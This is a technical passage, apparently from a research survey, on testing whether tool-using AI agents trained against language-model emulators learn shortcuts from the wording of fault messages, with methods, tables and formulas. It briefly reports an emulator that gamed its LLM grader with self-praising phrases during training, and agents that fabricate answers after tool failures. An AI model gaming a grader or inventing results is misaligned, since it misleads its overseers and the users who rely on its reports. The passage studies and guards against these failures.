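Agents also see problems in ordinary replies, as Kraishan's 26.8% baseline shows, so each sham fault needs a matched normal reply in plain wording. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses this kind of control to test programs that check an agent's work. It pairs faulty and clean versions of 637 episodes and scores each program by its detection rate on the faulty versions minus its false-alarm rate on the clean ones. A tester can do the same subtraction with sham faults. If an agent acts as though its call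 had failed after 41% of sham faults and 6% of plain replies, the wording accounts for 35 percentage points.

A sham fault is unfair if it doesn't clearly show that the action succeeded, so a second person should check each one. The test also misses shortcuts that affect only the choice of remedy. An agent might recognise the confirmed booking but, when a fault is real, still decide between retrying and searching by looking for "please try again shortly".

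### Renaming the tools

A tester who has no particular phrase to test can change many surface features at once while keeping the task the same. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with action names in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. Trajectory-SFT is supervised fine-tuning on recorded trajectories, usually from a stronger model. An agent trained this way may learn what each action does or only which words to produce.

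The PIPE method places a small program between the agent and its environment. The program replaces the action names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's calls back to the original names. The tasks and the environment's behavior stay the same, and the agent still gets a description of each action. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other uses meaningless labels such as z1 and z2. If the agent uses an old name, the program rejects the call.

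Gu and colleagues tested 16 environments from two collections. For AgentBench, they used four agents that other researchers had already fine-tuned on its trajectories: three sizes of AgentLM, and Agent-FLAN. For AgentGym, they fine-tuned two Qwen3 and two Gemma3 models themselves, so they could compare each model before and after training. They also tested three OpenAI models. These are some of the AgentGym scores, with the results for synonyms and meaningless labels averaged under "new names":

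| Model and environment | Original names, before training | Original names, after training | New names, before training | New names, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science experiments | 60.1 | 86.2 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma3-12B, science experiments | 38.7 | 84.7 | 32.7 | 53.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, household tasks | 7.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, household tasks | 46.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 |
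| Qwen3-8B, web shopping | 10.8 | 86.4 | 13.9 | 82.6 |

In the science experiments, training improved Qwen3-8B by 26 points with the original names but by only 10 with new ones, so about 60% of the gain depended on familiar names. In the household tasks, Gemma3-4B lost nearly all its gain with new names, and Qwen3-8B did worse with them than it had before training. In web shopping, Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain.

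The AgentBench results were also uneven. On its shopping tasks, the mid-sized AgentLM fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless labels. On database tasks, the largest AgentLM fell from 42 to 2 and 13.3 under the same two changes, while the smallest improved slightly. Agent-FLAN was often less affected. Its developers had designed its training to avoid overfitting to a format, but Gu and colleagues didn't test whether that was the reason.

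Trained agents often kept using the old names even after the program rejected them. In the science experiments, the trained Gemma3-4B made 13.2 such calls per task when the new names were synonyms and 14.3 when they were meaningless labels, compared with 0.15 and 0.01 before training. In one published shopping example, the agent received an error message with the instruction to use "press" instead of the invalid "click", and its next action was another "click". This resembles a failure to recover from a tool fault, because the agent didn't follow the correction. But a fixed program wrote the error, and the training trajectories came from ordinary environments, so the example doesn't show what agents learn from emulated faults.

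Gu and colleagues also measured preference directly by offering the original and synonym names together. For each task k, they counted the agent's calls under each name and calculated

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σₖ log((original callsₖ + 1) / (synonym callsₖ + 1)) )

IR stands for Interface Reliance, and K is the number of tasks. An IR of 1 means no preference, and 3 means the agent used the original name about three times as often as the synonym. The logarithm limits the influence of extreme tasks. If an agent makes one synonym call in one task and 20 original calls in another, the two ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but the IR is 3.2. Gu and colleagues also reversed the order of the two sets of names in a second run, to cancel any preference for whichever set came first.

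In the science experiments, training raised Gemma3-4B's IR from 0.88 to 7.69 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.53 to 2.65. In AgentBench's shopping environment, the two AgentLM models tested had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, so they showed no preference for the old names. But AgentLM's scores there had collapsed when only the new names worked, so attachment to the old names may not explain that failure. Gu and colleagues don't resolve the discrepancy.

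One proposed explanation is that agents learn names instead of meanings when they have to master many actions from limited data. The science environment has 26 names to replace. A database environment in the same collection has only one, and renaming it had little effect on the trained agents there. But AgentBench's shopping environment has only two actions and produced the largest drops, so the number of actions can't be the whole explanation.

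Renaming can also make a task harder for an agent that relies on no shortcut. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues didn't fine-tune, scored 36.2 in the same shopping environment with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with meaningless labels. Without a comparison from before training, a tester can't tell whether a drop in score comes from this added difficulty or from a shortcut. Some environments have only 20 or 25 tasks, so two more or two fewer successes change the score by 8 to 10 points.

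For tool faults, a tester could rename features of the error reply that only the emulator uses, such as a prefix or an invented field name. Renaming a standard code would be a mistake, because the agent may be right to rely on it. If a tester replaced 503 with "E17", an agent might do worse because it had lost a useful convention, even if the tool's description explained the new code. Renaming would not detect reliance on cues in timing or in ordinary sentences.

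### Held-out emulators and recorded errors

The broadest test replaces the emulator. The tester runs the agent against a held-out emulator, or replays errors recorded from live services, and compares the results with those from the training emulator. This test can expose a cue that nobody has identified. If the developer trains with a pool of emulators, the held-out emulator should come from outside the pool, preferably from a different model family.

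Testers should repeat the comparison at successive checkpoints, copies of the agent saved during training. If the score with the training emulator keeps rising while the score with the held-out one falls, as happened with Zeng and colleagues' simulated users, the agent may be adapting to its emulator. The gap can also narrow with more training. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of trajectories. On database tasks, its score with the original names rose early in training while its score with new names fell, but the gap later narrowed. In the science experiments, the gap lasted through all eight passes.

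A developer can use these curves to choose a checkpoint. The final test then needs another held-out emulator, because the chosen checkpoint may have done well on the first one partly by luck.

Recorded errors may be harder than emulated ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the agent relies on a cue they lack. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured such a difference in difficulty in hardware design. Twelve language models received a specification and a piece of circuit code, and judged whether the code was correct. For 42 designs, the test included both a real bug, made by a language model that had tried to write the code, and a synthetic bug, made by changing one element of correct code. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both conditions (22% and 21%), so the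 difference in missed bugs wasn't just due to a greater tendency to reject code.

Mahmud hadn't trained any of these models on the synthetic bugs, so a cue learned from that training can't explain the difference. He suggests that a synthetic bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one is in code that a model generated to look right. An agent that moved from emulated faults to live ones could show a similar drop without learning any shortcut.

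Recorded errors can also be mislabeled. Mahmud found that six designs labeled faulty worked and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the circuit simulator. These six accounted for half of the missed bugs in the full set of 120 designs. A tester who records live errors should check that each one has a clear right action and that the recorded cause is correct.

The mix of faults in a test set can also affect an agent's results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in invented answers, and the choice of model only 3.8%. Agents honestly reported failure in 78.1% of runs after a permission error and 53.4% after a demand to log in. If one test set contains more permission errors than another, an agent's results can differ even though it treats each type of fault the same way in both.

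Matched fault content separates difficulty from wording. The tester takes each recorded error and has the training emulator reword it without changing the cause. The invented figures below show how often two agents choose the right next action:

| Faults and wording | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated faults, training emulator's wording | 92% | 92% |
| Recorded faults, training emulator's wording | 66% | 88% |
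| Recorded faults, original wording | 64% | 64% |

Both agents lose 28 points when they move from emulated to recorded faults. Agent A loses 26 of them when the faults change but the wording stays familiar, so its drop is mostly due to the recorded faults being harder. Agent B loses 4 points at that step and another 24 when the familiar wording disappears.

Agent B still might not rely on a shortcut, because the emulator may have made the errors easier to handle by adding an explanation or naming the next action. The tester can check this by running the same test on the agent from before training. If the emulator's wording raises that agent's score by 10 points, only 14 of Agent B's 24 points are evidence of something it learned in training.

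Testing with a held-out emulator can also miss a shortcut. The two emulators may share phrases, especially if one was trained on the other's output, and changing the emulator doesn't change the schedule that determines when faults occur. Recorded errors can test the agent's first action but not the rest of its recovery, because a recording has no responses to calls that nobody made at the time.

### Distrust before there is evidence

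After a silent fault, an agent should become suspicious when it sees evidence against the reply. If it becomes suspicious earlier, it may be reacting to the way the emulator writes false replies.

To study such cases, a tester has to know when the evidence appeared. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded this for 1,191 faulty runs of five agents on airline and shop tasks. For each fault, they defined in advance which observation would refute the false reply. They then found the step where the agent could first see that observation and the step where it first used the affected information. The evidence could arrive before the first use, after it, or never.

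In one of the four faults, an agent changes a reservation and the tool returns a success message without making the change. Reading the reservation again would expose the problem. In 101 of the 141 such runs in the main analysis, the agent relied on the false message. Of those 101 agents, 17 had seen evidence that the message was false before they first relied on it, 27 saw it afterwards, and 57 never did. A tester who counted all 101 as ignoring contrary evidence would therefore be wrong about most of them.

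Whether an agent checked also depended on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false message in all 115, up from 76. An agent that checks its work may therefore be responding to an interface prompt rather than doubting the reply.

He and colleagues' timeline makes it possible to test for shortcuts, although they didn't look for them. The reasoning here is an inference from their method. An agent is probably relying on a cue if, before any evidence against the false replies is visible, it distrusts them more often than true replies at matched points in the same tasks, since something other than the evidence must distinguish the two. For example, if the agent re-reads the reservation after 34% of false success messages and 9% of true ones, the 25-point gap is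 worth investigating. The true replies are a necessary control because a careful agent may check every booking.

The tester must score the agent's decision to check, not what it does afterward, because the check produces the evidence. He and colleagues treat their comparisons as descriptive for the same reason, because the agent's own actions determine when evidence arrives.

The test works only if the evidence against a false reply can arrive after the reply. In two of the four faults, that evidence came in the same message as the false value, so there was no period before it to examine. The test also depends on what generates the false reply. The program from He and colleagues kept the tool's normal success message, so there was no difference in wording for an agent to notice. An emulator that has to write a false confirmation may word it differently from a true one.

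An agent can reasonably distrust a reply before it has evidence against it. He et al. count an observation as evidence only if it is enough to contradict the reply, so a fare that merely looks too low doesn't qualify. An agent that checks such a fare is responding to content rather than to a stylistic cue. To rule this out, the tester can give the false reply plausible values and exactly the same wording as a true one, then see whether the agent still treats the two differently. The test also misses an agent that notices the cue but doesn't visibly act on it.

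Automated methods often fail to find the exact step where an agent first relies on a false reply. The best one that He and colleagues tried found it in only 51% of the relevant runs. Human reviewers agreed on the exact step in 84 of the 86 runs where all of them located one. Testers should therefore check a sample of any automatic labels by hand.

### The order in which to run the tests

The developer should start with the tests that take the least effort, even though they prove less. Before training, this means running classifiers on the emulator's output to list possible cues, then giving the untrained agent a small swap test and a set of sham faults as a baseline. Yang and colleagues' results can help rank which cues deserve attention. They varied how consistently an instruction to use answer tags accompanied factual questions, and the shortcut appeared at 80% or more and almost vanished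 at 70% or less. They tested one cue, with one training run at each level, so a cue that falls below 80% is not necessarily safe.

At every checkpoint during training, the developer should compare the agent's performance on faults from the training emulator with its performance on faults from a held-out emulator. This comparison can be automated and doesn't require a hypothesis about the cue. If a gap opens, the developer should match the fault content across the two emulators before running a swap test, which would be wasted effort if the held-out faults are just harder.

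If the gap remains after matching, the developer should run a full swap test on the most suspected phrases, with about 160 pairs for each phrase and kind of fault, and add sham faults to the same batch. Renaming is worth trying when none of the suspected phrases has an effect, or when the agent keeps making calls in a format that the tool has rejected. The test for early distrust is useful only if training included silent faults, and it takes the most manual work.

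The final test should use errors recorded from live services and run on the checkpoint the developer intends to release. This test is needed even if the agent always performed as well with the held-out emulator as with the training emulator, because both emulators may share a stylistic pattern that no live service has.

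## What varying the emulator removes, and what it leaves

An agent may be less likely to depend on one emulator's wording if it trains against several emulators that word faults differently. The case for such an emulator pool has four premises:

1. Emulators differ in the cues they produce.
2. Mixing emulators makes each cue a poor guide to the right action.
3. The agent can't keep a separate rule for each emulator.
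4. The pool resembles real tools closely enough for the result to carry over.

The idea comes from robotics, where developers call it domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues described it in 2017 as a way to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. *AgentRobustBench* explains that during training, the developer randomly varies features of the simulation, such as textures, masses, friction and sensor noise, across a wide range. The robot is then less likely to meet real-world conditions outside those it has experienced. Some versions widen the range as the robot improves, or adjust it after trials on a real robot.

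*AgentRobustBench* applies the method to tool-using agents. It adds distracting tools, misleading descriptions, transient errors, and noise in user requests and tool descriptions. Wording is harder to randomise than friction. A developer can draw a friction value independently of everything else in the simulation, but an emulator is given the fault before it writes the message, so its wording still depends on the fault. A second emulator adds a different link between fault and wording, but neither link becomes unreliable unless the two conflict.

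### How emulators differ

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same tool calls, along with the tool's code and the state of the environment before each call. Each model had to write the tool's reply and list the resulting changes. Running the code supplied the correct answers.

The call failed in 20 of the tests. Six models reproduced the exact error reply in 80–95% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15%. The correct replies contained a status field and a message, but Sonnet usually returned only the message. MiniMax-M2.7 kept the status field in most errors but often dropped it from successful replies. An agent trained only against MiniMax might therefore learn that a status field means failure. That rule would fail with GLM-5, which reproduced most replies of both kinds exactly. Twenty failures are too few to estimate precise rates,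 but the gap between Sonnet and the others is too wide to be chance.

Emulators also differ in how lenient they are. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compares simulated users with identical personas and instructions but different underlying language models. The DeepSeek-V3.2 user was so strict that two untrained agents almost never got it to accept a proposal. If tool emulators vary in the same way, one might reject a date in the wrong format while another silently corrects it.

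### How much mixing breaks the phrase rule

In the invented example of the two rules, an agent that retried whenever it saw "please try again shortly" was right on 95% of emulated faults, and an agent that followed the error code was right on 90%. Suppose a second emulator puts the phrase in half its error messages, whatever the fault. The phrase rule is then right only half the time with that emulator. If the second emulator supplies a share q of the episodes, the phrase rule's overall accuracy is

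0.95(1 − q) + 0.50q = 0.95 − 0.45q

This falls below the code rule's 90% once q exceeds about 11%. If the second emulator reverses the phrase, using it for 5% of transient faults and 95% of permanent ones, the phrase rule is right on only 5% of that emulator's faults. Its overall accuracy is then 0.95 − 0.90q, which falls below 90% once q exceeds about 6%. In a pool of eight emulators with equal shares, one emulator of either kind would be enough to make the phrase rule less accurate than the code rule.

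The threshold also depends on how well the agent understands the faults. Let p be the phrase's accuracy with the first emulator and r the accuracy the agent can reach from the fault content. With an uninformative second emulator, the phrase rule loses when

q > (p − r) / (p − 0.5)

If the agent can reach only 60% from the content, the threshold rises from 11% to 78%. A pool therefore gives such an agent much less reason to stop relying on the phrase. A developer could teach the agent what common error codes mean before training it with faults.

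A second emulator that never uses the phrase weakens its link to transient faults less than one that uses it at random. If the second emulator never uses the phrase, every occurrence comes from the first, so the phrase still indicates a transient fault 95% of the time. Once the second emulator's share exceeds about 6%, the best rule on the emulated faults is to retry if the phrase appears and otherwise follow the code. On live services that use the phrase in 10% of each kind of fault, this rule would be right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the phrase rule and 90% for the code rule alone.

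In practice, an absent phrase may help more than this calculation suggests. The shortcut that Yang and colleagues studied almost vanished when the cue accompanied 70% or less of the factual questions, so their agents didn't exploit every regularity that could have helped them.

### An agent that can tell the emulators apart

Mixing makes the phrase unprofitable only if the agent treats all emulators alike. Suppose the agent recognises the first emulator by its layout. It can follow the phrase there and the code elsewhere, which gives an accuracy of 0.95(1 − q) + 0.90q, or 0.95 − 0.05q. These figures are for a second emulator that uses the phrase at random:

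| Second emulator's share of episodes | Phrase rule | Code rule | Separate rule for each emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 90% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 90% | 92.5% |

If the second emulator reverses the phrase, the agent can learn a second shortcut by reversing its rule for that emulator, and stay at 95% whatever the mixture.

Giving every emulator the same proportion of transient and permanent faults doesn't prevent this. The agent then can't infer the right action from the emulator's identity alone, but it can still use that identity to interpret the phrase. It may also have plenty of evidence about which emulator it faces, because it has often read several successful replies before the first fault. When the agent later meets a live service, its behaviour depends on which emulator the service resembles. If the service resembles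 the first one, the agent follows the phrase and is right half the time.

Adding emulators makes it harder for the agent to learn a separate rule for each one. With 10,000 training faults, a pool of two emulators gives the agent 5,000 examples from each, while a pool of 50 gives it 200 from each. But the agent doesn't need 50 rules if a shared feature, such as the missing status field, divides the emulators into two groups.

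Another option is to switch emulators between replies in the same episode, so that earlier replies can't be used to predict which emulator will write the next one. This works only if something other than the emulators keeps track of the environment. Otherwise, one emulator may confirm a booking and the next may report that it doesn't exist.

To check for separate rules, a tester can run the swap test in each emulator's style and analyse each style separately.

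### Temperature, prompts, model families and timing

Developers can vary several things about an emulator, and each affects different cues:

| What varies | Cues it can weaken | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Habitual choices of words | Prefixes and layouts required by the prompt |
| Prompt | Example phrases, prefixes, length, advice | The model's own habits |
| Model family | One model's phrases and layout | Habits that models share, and anything in a shared prompt |
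| Fault timing | Step number, number of faults, which tool fails | All wording |

Temperature is the easiest to change. If the odds between two openings are k to 1 at temperature 1, sampling at temperature T makes them k^(1/T) to 1. Suppose a model at temperature 1 opens 95% of its overload messages and 5% of its missing-fare messages with "It looks like". The odds are 19 to 1 for that opening in overload messages and 19 to 1 against it in missing-fare messages. At temperature 2 both fall to about 4.4 to 1, so the opening predicts the fault 81% of the time instead of 95%. But raising the temperature also flattens every other choice the model makes, including the digits of a fare and the name of a missing field, so a developer can't raise it far without corrupting the fault content.

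A higher temperature prevented the decline that Zeng and colleagues saw with an unfamiliar simulated user, but they call it only an initial step and recommend simulators built on different models. The prompt has to change too, because if every emulator receives the same five example errors starting with "Error:", they will probably all use that prefix.

Changing the prompt can alter the situations the agent faces as well as the phrasing. Giving a simulated user a persona, such as an impatient customer, changes the user's demands. Similarly, an emulated tool might validate every argument before running a call, or return partial results. This variety gives the agent useful practice, but it doesn't make the phrase in a timeout message any less predictive.

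Changing the emulator does not alter a fixed fault schedule. If all timeouts occur at step 2, their timing remains one of the simplest cues, even with a large pool of emulators. Varying the schedule does not require a language model, because a program can draw the step, the tool and the number of faults independently of the cause.

### Training with one simulated user or several

No published experiment seems to compare training on tool faults from one emulator with training on faults from several. In the nearest comparison, *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used simulated users to train dialogue systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about services such as hotels and trains. The system trained with several user simulators did better than those trained with one, and it also did better with simulators that weren't used in its training. This supports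 the general idea of using several emulators, but several simulators can expose a system to more kinds of request as well as more phrasings, so the improvement may not come from removing shortcuts.

Older experiments show that a system can adapt closely to a single simulator. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reports a test of six systems, each trained with a different simulator. Each system had 200 conversations with each of the six simulators. The systems usually did best with the simulator they were trained with, but high success rates with that simulator didn't mean that human users were satisfied.

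Some simulators produce policies that transfer better to other simulators. *ConvLab-3* (2022) compares three simulators. A policy trained with ABUS, which follows hand-written rules, excelled only with ABUS. A policy trained with GenTUS, which learned from data, did best with GenTUS and the third simulator, and with ABUS it did only slightly worse than the ABUS-trained policy. *DuetSim* (2024) describes a simulator built from two language models that was harder to satisfy than ABUS. Training on the harder simulator and testing on ABUS worked much better than the reverse. A developer who uses a single emulator may therefore gain a good deal by choosing a better one.

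Two recent results also suggest that training with one simulator can produce skills that carry over to others. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, agents trained with one simulated user improved with all six unfamiliar ones in the test. In *MIMESIS* (2026), replacing GPT-5.5 with a purpose-trained user simulator raised the agent's average score with all nine test users, none of which were used in its training, and the mean rose from 26.10 to 29.54. Neither experiment isolates reactions to wording, so an agent could have improved overall and still picked up a few of its simulator's cues.

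### Choosing the fault separately from its wording

A pool of complete emulators varies both the content of faults and their wording. A developer can control content and wording separately by using a program to select each fault and language models only to word it.

For the booking agent, the program might set the third call to fail because the server is overloaded, and the next call to succeed. It records these facts and sends the relevant ones to a randomly chosen model, which writes the reply. The model isn't given the right next action or the correct form of the agent's call, so it can't leak either. A second check confirms that the reply contains the cause and doesn't add false details. When the agent repeats the call, the program makes it succeed, as a transient fault requires.

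The same models should also phrase the normal replies, so that prose doesn't become a sign of failure. Some normal replies should look like faults, such as a successful search whose results include a document titled "Error 503".

Choosing the wording model at random doesn't fully separate wording from content, because a model given "server overloaded" may still add "please try again shortly". The program therefore has to choose some of the style as well. It can randomly choose the opening, length, layout and whether to include advice without looking at the fault, then instruct the model to follow those choices. Discarding unsuitable messages afterwards would be wasteful. Suppose "please try again shortly" appears in 950 of 1,000 transient messages and 50 of 1,000 permanent ones. For it to appear in exactly half of each group, the developer could keep only 100 messages from each, or 10% of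 the total.

Some advice can't be randomised without making the message misleading. For example, "Please try again shortly" is poor advice when a fare is no longer available and won't return. Live services sometimes give bad advice, and an agent should learn to check it against the rest of the error. But if half of all permanent faults came with wrong advice to retry, the agent might learn to ignore advice that would help it in deployment. The developer should make advice about as reliable as it is in real services, which requires a sample of their errors. If no sample exists, it is safer to leave most advice out.

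This method covers only the faults the program's developer thought to include. A language model given more freedom may invent a failure nobody planned, but it may also get the consequences wrong. A developer could ask models to propose new faults before training, check them by hand, and add the good ones to the program's list.

### Emulators trained on real replies

A developer can make one emulator more realistic instead of widening the range of artificial replies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two emulators trained to predict what an environment returns after an agent's action. The team used more than 10 million trajectories from seven kinds of real environment, including command lines, web search and tool servers. It then trained the emulators further with reinforcement learning, in which a language model compared each prediction with the real reply.

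The team then used the larger emulator to train an agent on simulated office and coding tasks, and compared it with an ordinary language model in the same role:

| Training of the agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| With Qwen3.6-Plus as emulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| With Qwen-AgentWorld as emulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Another experiment resembles the separation of content from wording. The team gave the emulator instructions for each turn, which could call for an intermittent error, an incomplete result or a partial failure. On MCPMark, a test with real tools, the agent scored 21.5% before training, 24.6% after training without the instructions and 33.8% after training with them. On Tool Decathlon, another such test, it scored 32.4%, 31.5% and 36.1% respectively.

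The team argues that tests in real environments eliminate the concern that agents improved by exploiting artefacts of the simulator. The tests show that much of what the agents learned was useful outside it. But, as with Simia's results, scores on whole tasks don't measure recovery from faults separately. The instructions also described the responses and final state that a successful task required, so the gain may not have come from practice with errors.

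A separate result shows how an emulator's design can shape an agent's habits. For web search, the team instructed the emulator to keep full answers out of the search summaries, so that the agent had to open the pages. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0. An agent trained with a live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information. The emulator-trained agent scored higher on the test, 50.3% against 45.6%, so opening more pages apparently helped. An accidental pattern in an emulator's replies could shape behaviour just as strongly.

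Training on real replies also doesn't guarantee realistic faults. The Qwen Team excluded trajectories from screen-based tasks that were disrupted by environment failures such as HTTP errors. It also skipped turns in which agents repeated a cycle of bad output, errors and retries. Both steps make sense for teaching an emulator how environments normally respond, but they remove some of the examples it would need to imitate failures. The data did include public records with rare API errors. A developer who wants realistic faults should check how many errors remain after filtering.

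Training the emulator can create a new cue. During reinforcement learning, the emulator began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which the language model grading it scored higher. The team countered this with programmed checks and exact matching where the correct output was known. Without these measures, an agent could have learned to trust a phrase that no real tool uses.

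### Simulated users trained on conversations

The clearest test of realism against prompting comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. Some of these users were language models told to play a person, with or without varied personas. Another was the same 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the human side of real conversations. The researchers then tested each assistant with several simulated users and scored the conversations from 0 to 100:

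| Assistant's training partner | Score with basic role-play user | Score with fine-tuned user | Score with a second fine-tuned user, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with varied personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

When tested with the basic role-play user, the trained assistants scored almost equally well. With the unseen user, the assistant trained on basic role-play kept 12 points of its 20-point gain, and training with varied personas closed only part of the gap between basic role-play and the fine-tuned user. Training with another role-play version, which opened with real users' messages but had no personas, led to a score of 74.7 with the unseen user, so the personas may explain only part of the 76.8 reached with varied personas.

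Suh and colleagues also had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. People preferred the assistant trained on basic role-play to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, using a larger fine-tuned model improved results significantly, but using a larger role-play model did not.

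These results suggest that developers should prioritize real data over more or larger prompted emulators. They don't test a pool of simulators, because each assistant had only one. The fine-tuned user simulator may also have behaved in more varied ways than the role-play ones, so the effects of realism and variety are hard to separate. The assistants did not differ significantly on maths and coding, where answers are right or wrong. Recovery from a tool fault also often has a right answer, so the effect there could be smaller.

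Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, explain why small errors in a simulator might matter in long conversations. For a fixed agent, they prove that

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ

J is the agent's expected total reward, H is the number of turns, and R_max is the largest reward available per turn. The sum runs from turn 0 to turn H − 1, and δᵢ measures how far the simulator's distribution of replies differs from the real one at turn i. If δᵢ is 0.1 at every turn, the bound is 1.5 × R_max for five turns and 5.5 × R_max for ten. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the possible gap because an early error can affect every later turn.

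The bound has little practical use for tool faults because δ counts harmless differences along with harmful ones. Rewriting "Fare not found" as "No such fare" can increase δ as much as replacing it with "Server overloaded", though only the second change calls for a different action.

Wang and colleagues compared a prompted simulator with an aligned one, which was fine-tuned to imitate reference conversations. On a document-editing task, training with the prompted simulator lowered the agent's score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with the aligned one raised it to 34.6. On maths tutoring, the score rose from 82.3% to 89.3% with the prompted simulator and to 91.5% with the aligned one, but those two results are too close to distinguish given the variation between runs.

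The paper describes the method as alignment with human behaviour, but in these experiments a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in the reference conversations. An emulator aligned this way may pick up the larger model's habits. Tool developers can often avoid this problem because their logs contain replies from the real services.

### Shared habits

The first premise of the case for variation holds for only some cues. If every model in a pool generates "please try again shortly" when emulating an overload, mixing the models leaves that phrase as predictive as before. Models are likely to share such patterns because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's output.

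To look for cues that emulators share, a developer can remove the fault content from the messages, train a classifier on those from all but one emulator, and test it on those from the emulator left out. If the classifier still predicts the right action there but fails on live errors, the emulators share a cue, and adding more models of the same sort may not help.

A better remedy is to add to the pool replies that no language model wrote, such as fixed templates, bare status codes and errors recorded from live services. These replies also support the fourth premise. Ten polite, helpful emulators may differ in many ways and still never produce a reply as short as "503", so an agent trained only on their messages would not have seen one. Domain randomisation needs a range of training conditions that covers real ones, and adding emulators doesn't necessarily widen that range.

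### Wrong states

Adding weaker emulators for the sake of variety can make the environment itself wrong. Liu and colleagues' *EnvSimBench* results show how often even strong models fail to work out what a tool call changes. The test counts an answer as correct only if the whole resulting state matches:

| Result of the call | Tests | Correct state, range across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Call fails | 20 | 100% |
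| Call succeeds, nothing changes | 80 | 99–100% |
| 1–2 changes | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 changes | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 changes | 50 | 4–28% |

The models did well on failed calls, because a failed call in this test leaves the state unchanged. But an error in recording a successful call can cause a false fault later. An emulator might confirm a booking but fail to record it, then return "Booking not found" for a valid cancellation request. The agent may learn to make a second booking, when a live service would have cancelled the first.

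The agent often can't see an error in the emulator's state when it happens. For four of the models, the reply was exactly right in 50–64% of the cases where they got the state wrong after three or more changes. The test was strict, and some changes, such as the time on a server's clock, were impossible to predict. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But they received the full state and the tool's code, which many emulators don't have.

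Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) warn of a similar problem in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*: errors in groups of learned user models can spread quickly into the agent's behaviour. Their method limits how much the agent interacts with the group. When emulating tools, a developer can go further by using a program to keep the state and the models only to word the replies. A weak model can then contribute its style without determining whether a booking exists, if the developer checks that its messages are accurate.

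### The cost of a pool

A pool requires the developer to run several models, adapt a prompt to each and check more output. The extra cost depends heavily on how the pool is used. If a second emulator costs five times as much per episode as the first and supplies 20% of the episodes, the total cost is 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times that of using the first emulator alone. In the phrase example, a 20% share is above both thresholds, provided the agent doesn't learn to tell the emulators apart.

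If the models are used only to word replies, the developer can prepare the error messages before training. If each of five models wrote 20 versions of the message for each of 60 kinds of fault, there would be 6,000 messages, with placeholders for the names of fares and passengers. In a training run with 120,000 faults, each message would appear about 20 times. An agent could memorise some of them, so the developer should reserve several versions of each fault's message, and all the messages from at least one model, for testing.

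Normal replies are harder to prepare because they depend more on what the agent requests. A program can supply the data, and a small model can put it into one of several layouts during training. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a small model can do this kind of specialised work. Their fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model reproduced 79.5% of the tools' replies exactly, close to the best large model's 80.5%, although it too got the state wrong in more than half of all the tests.
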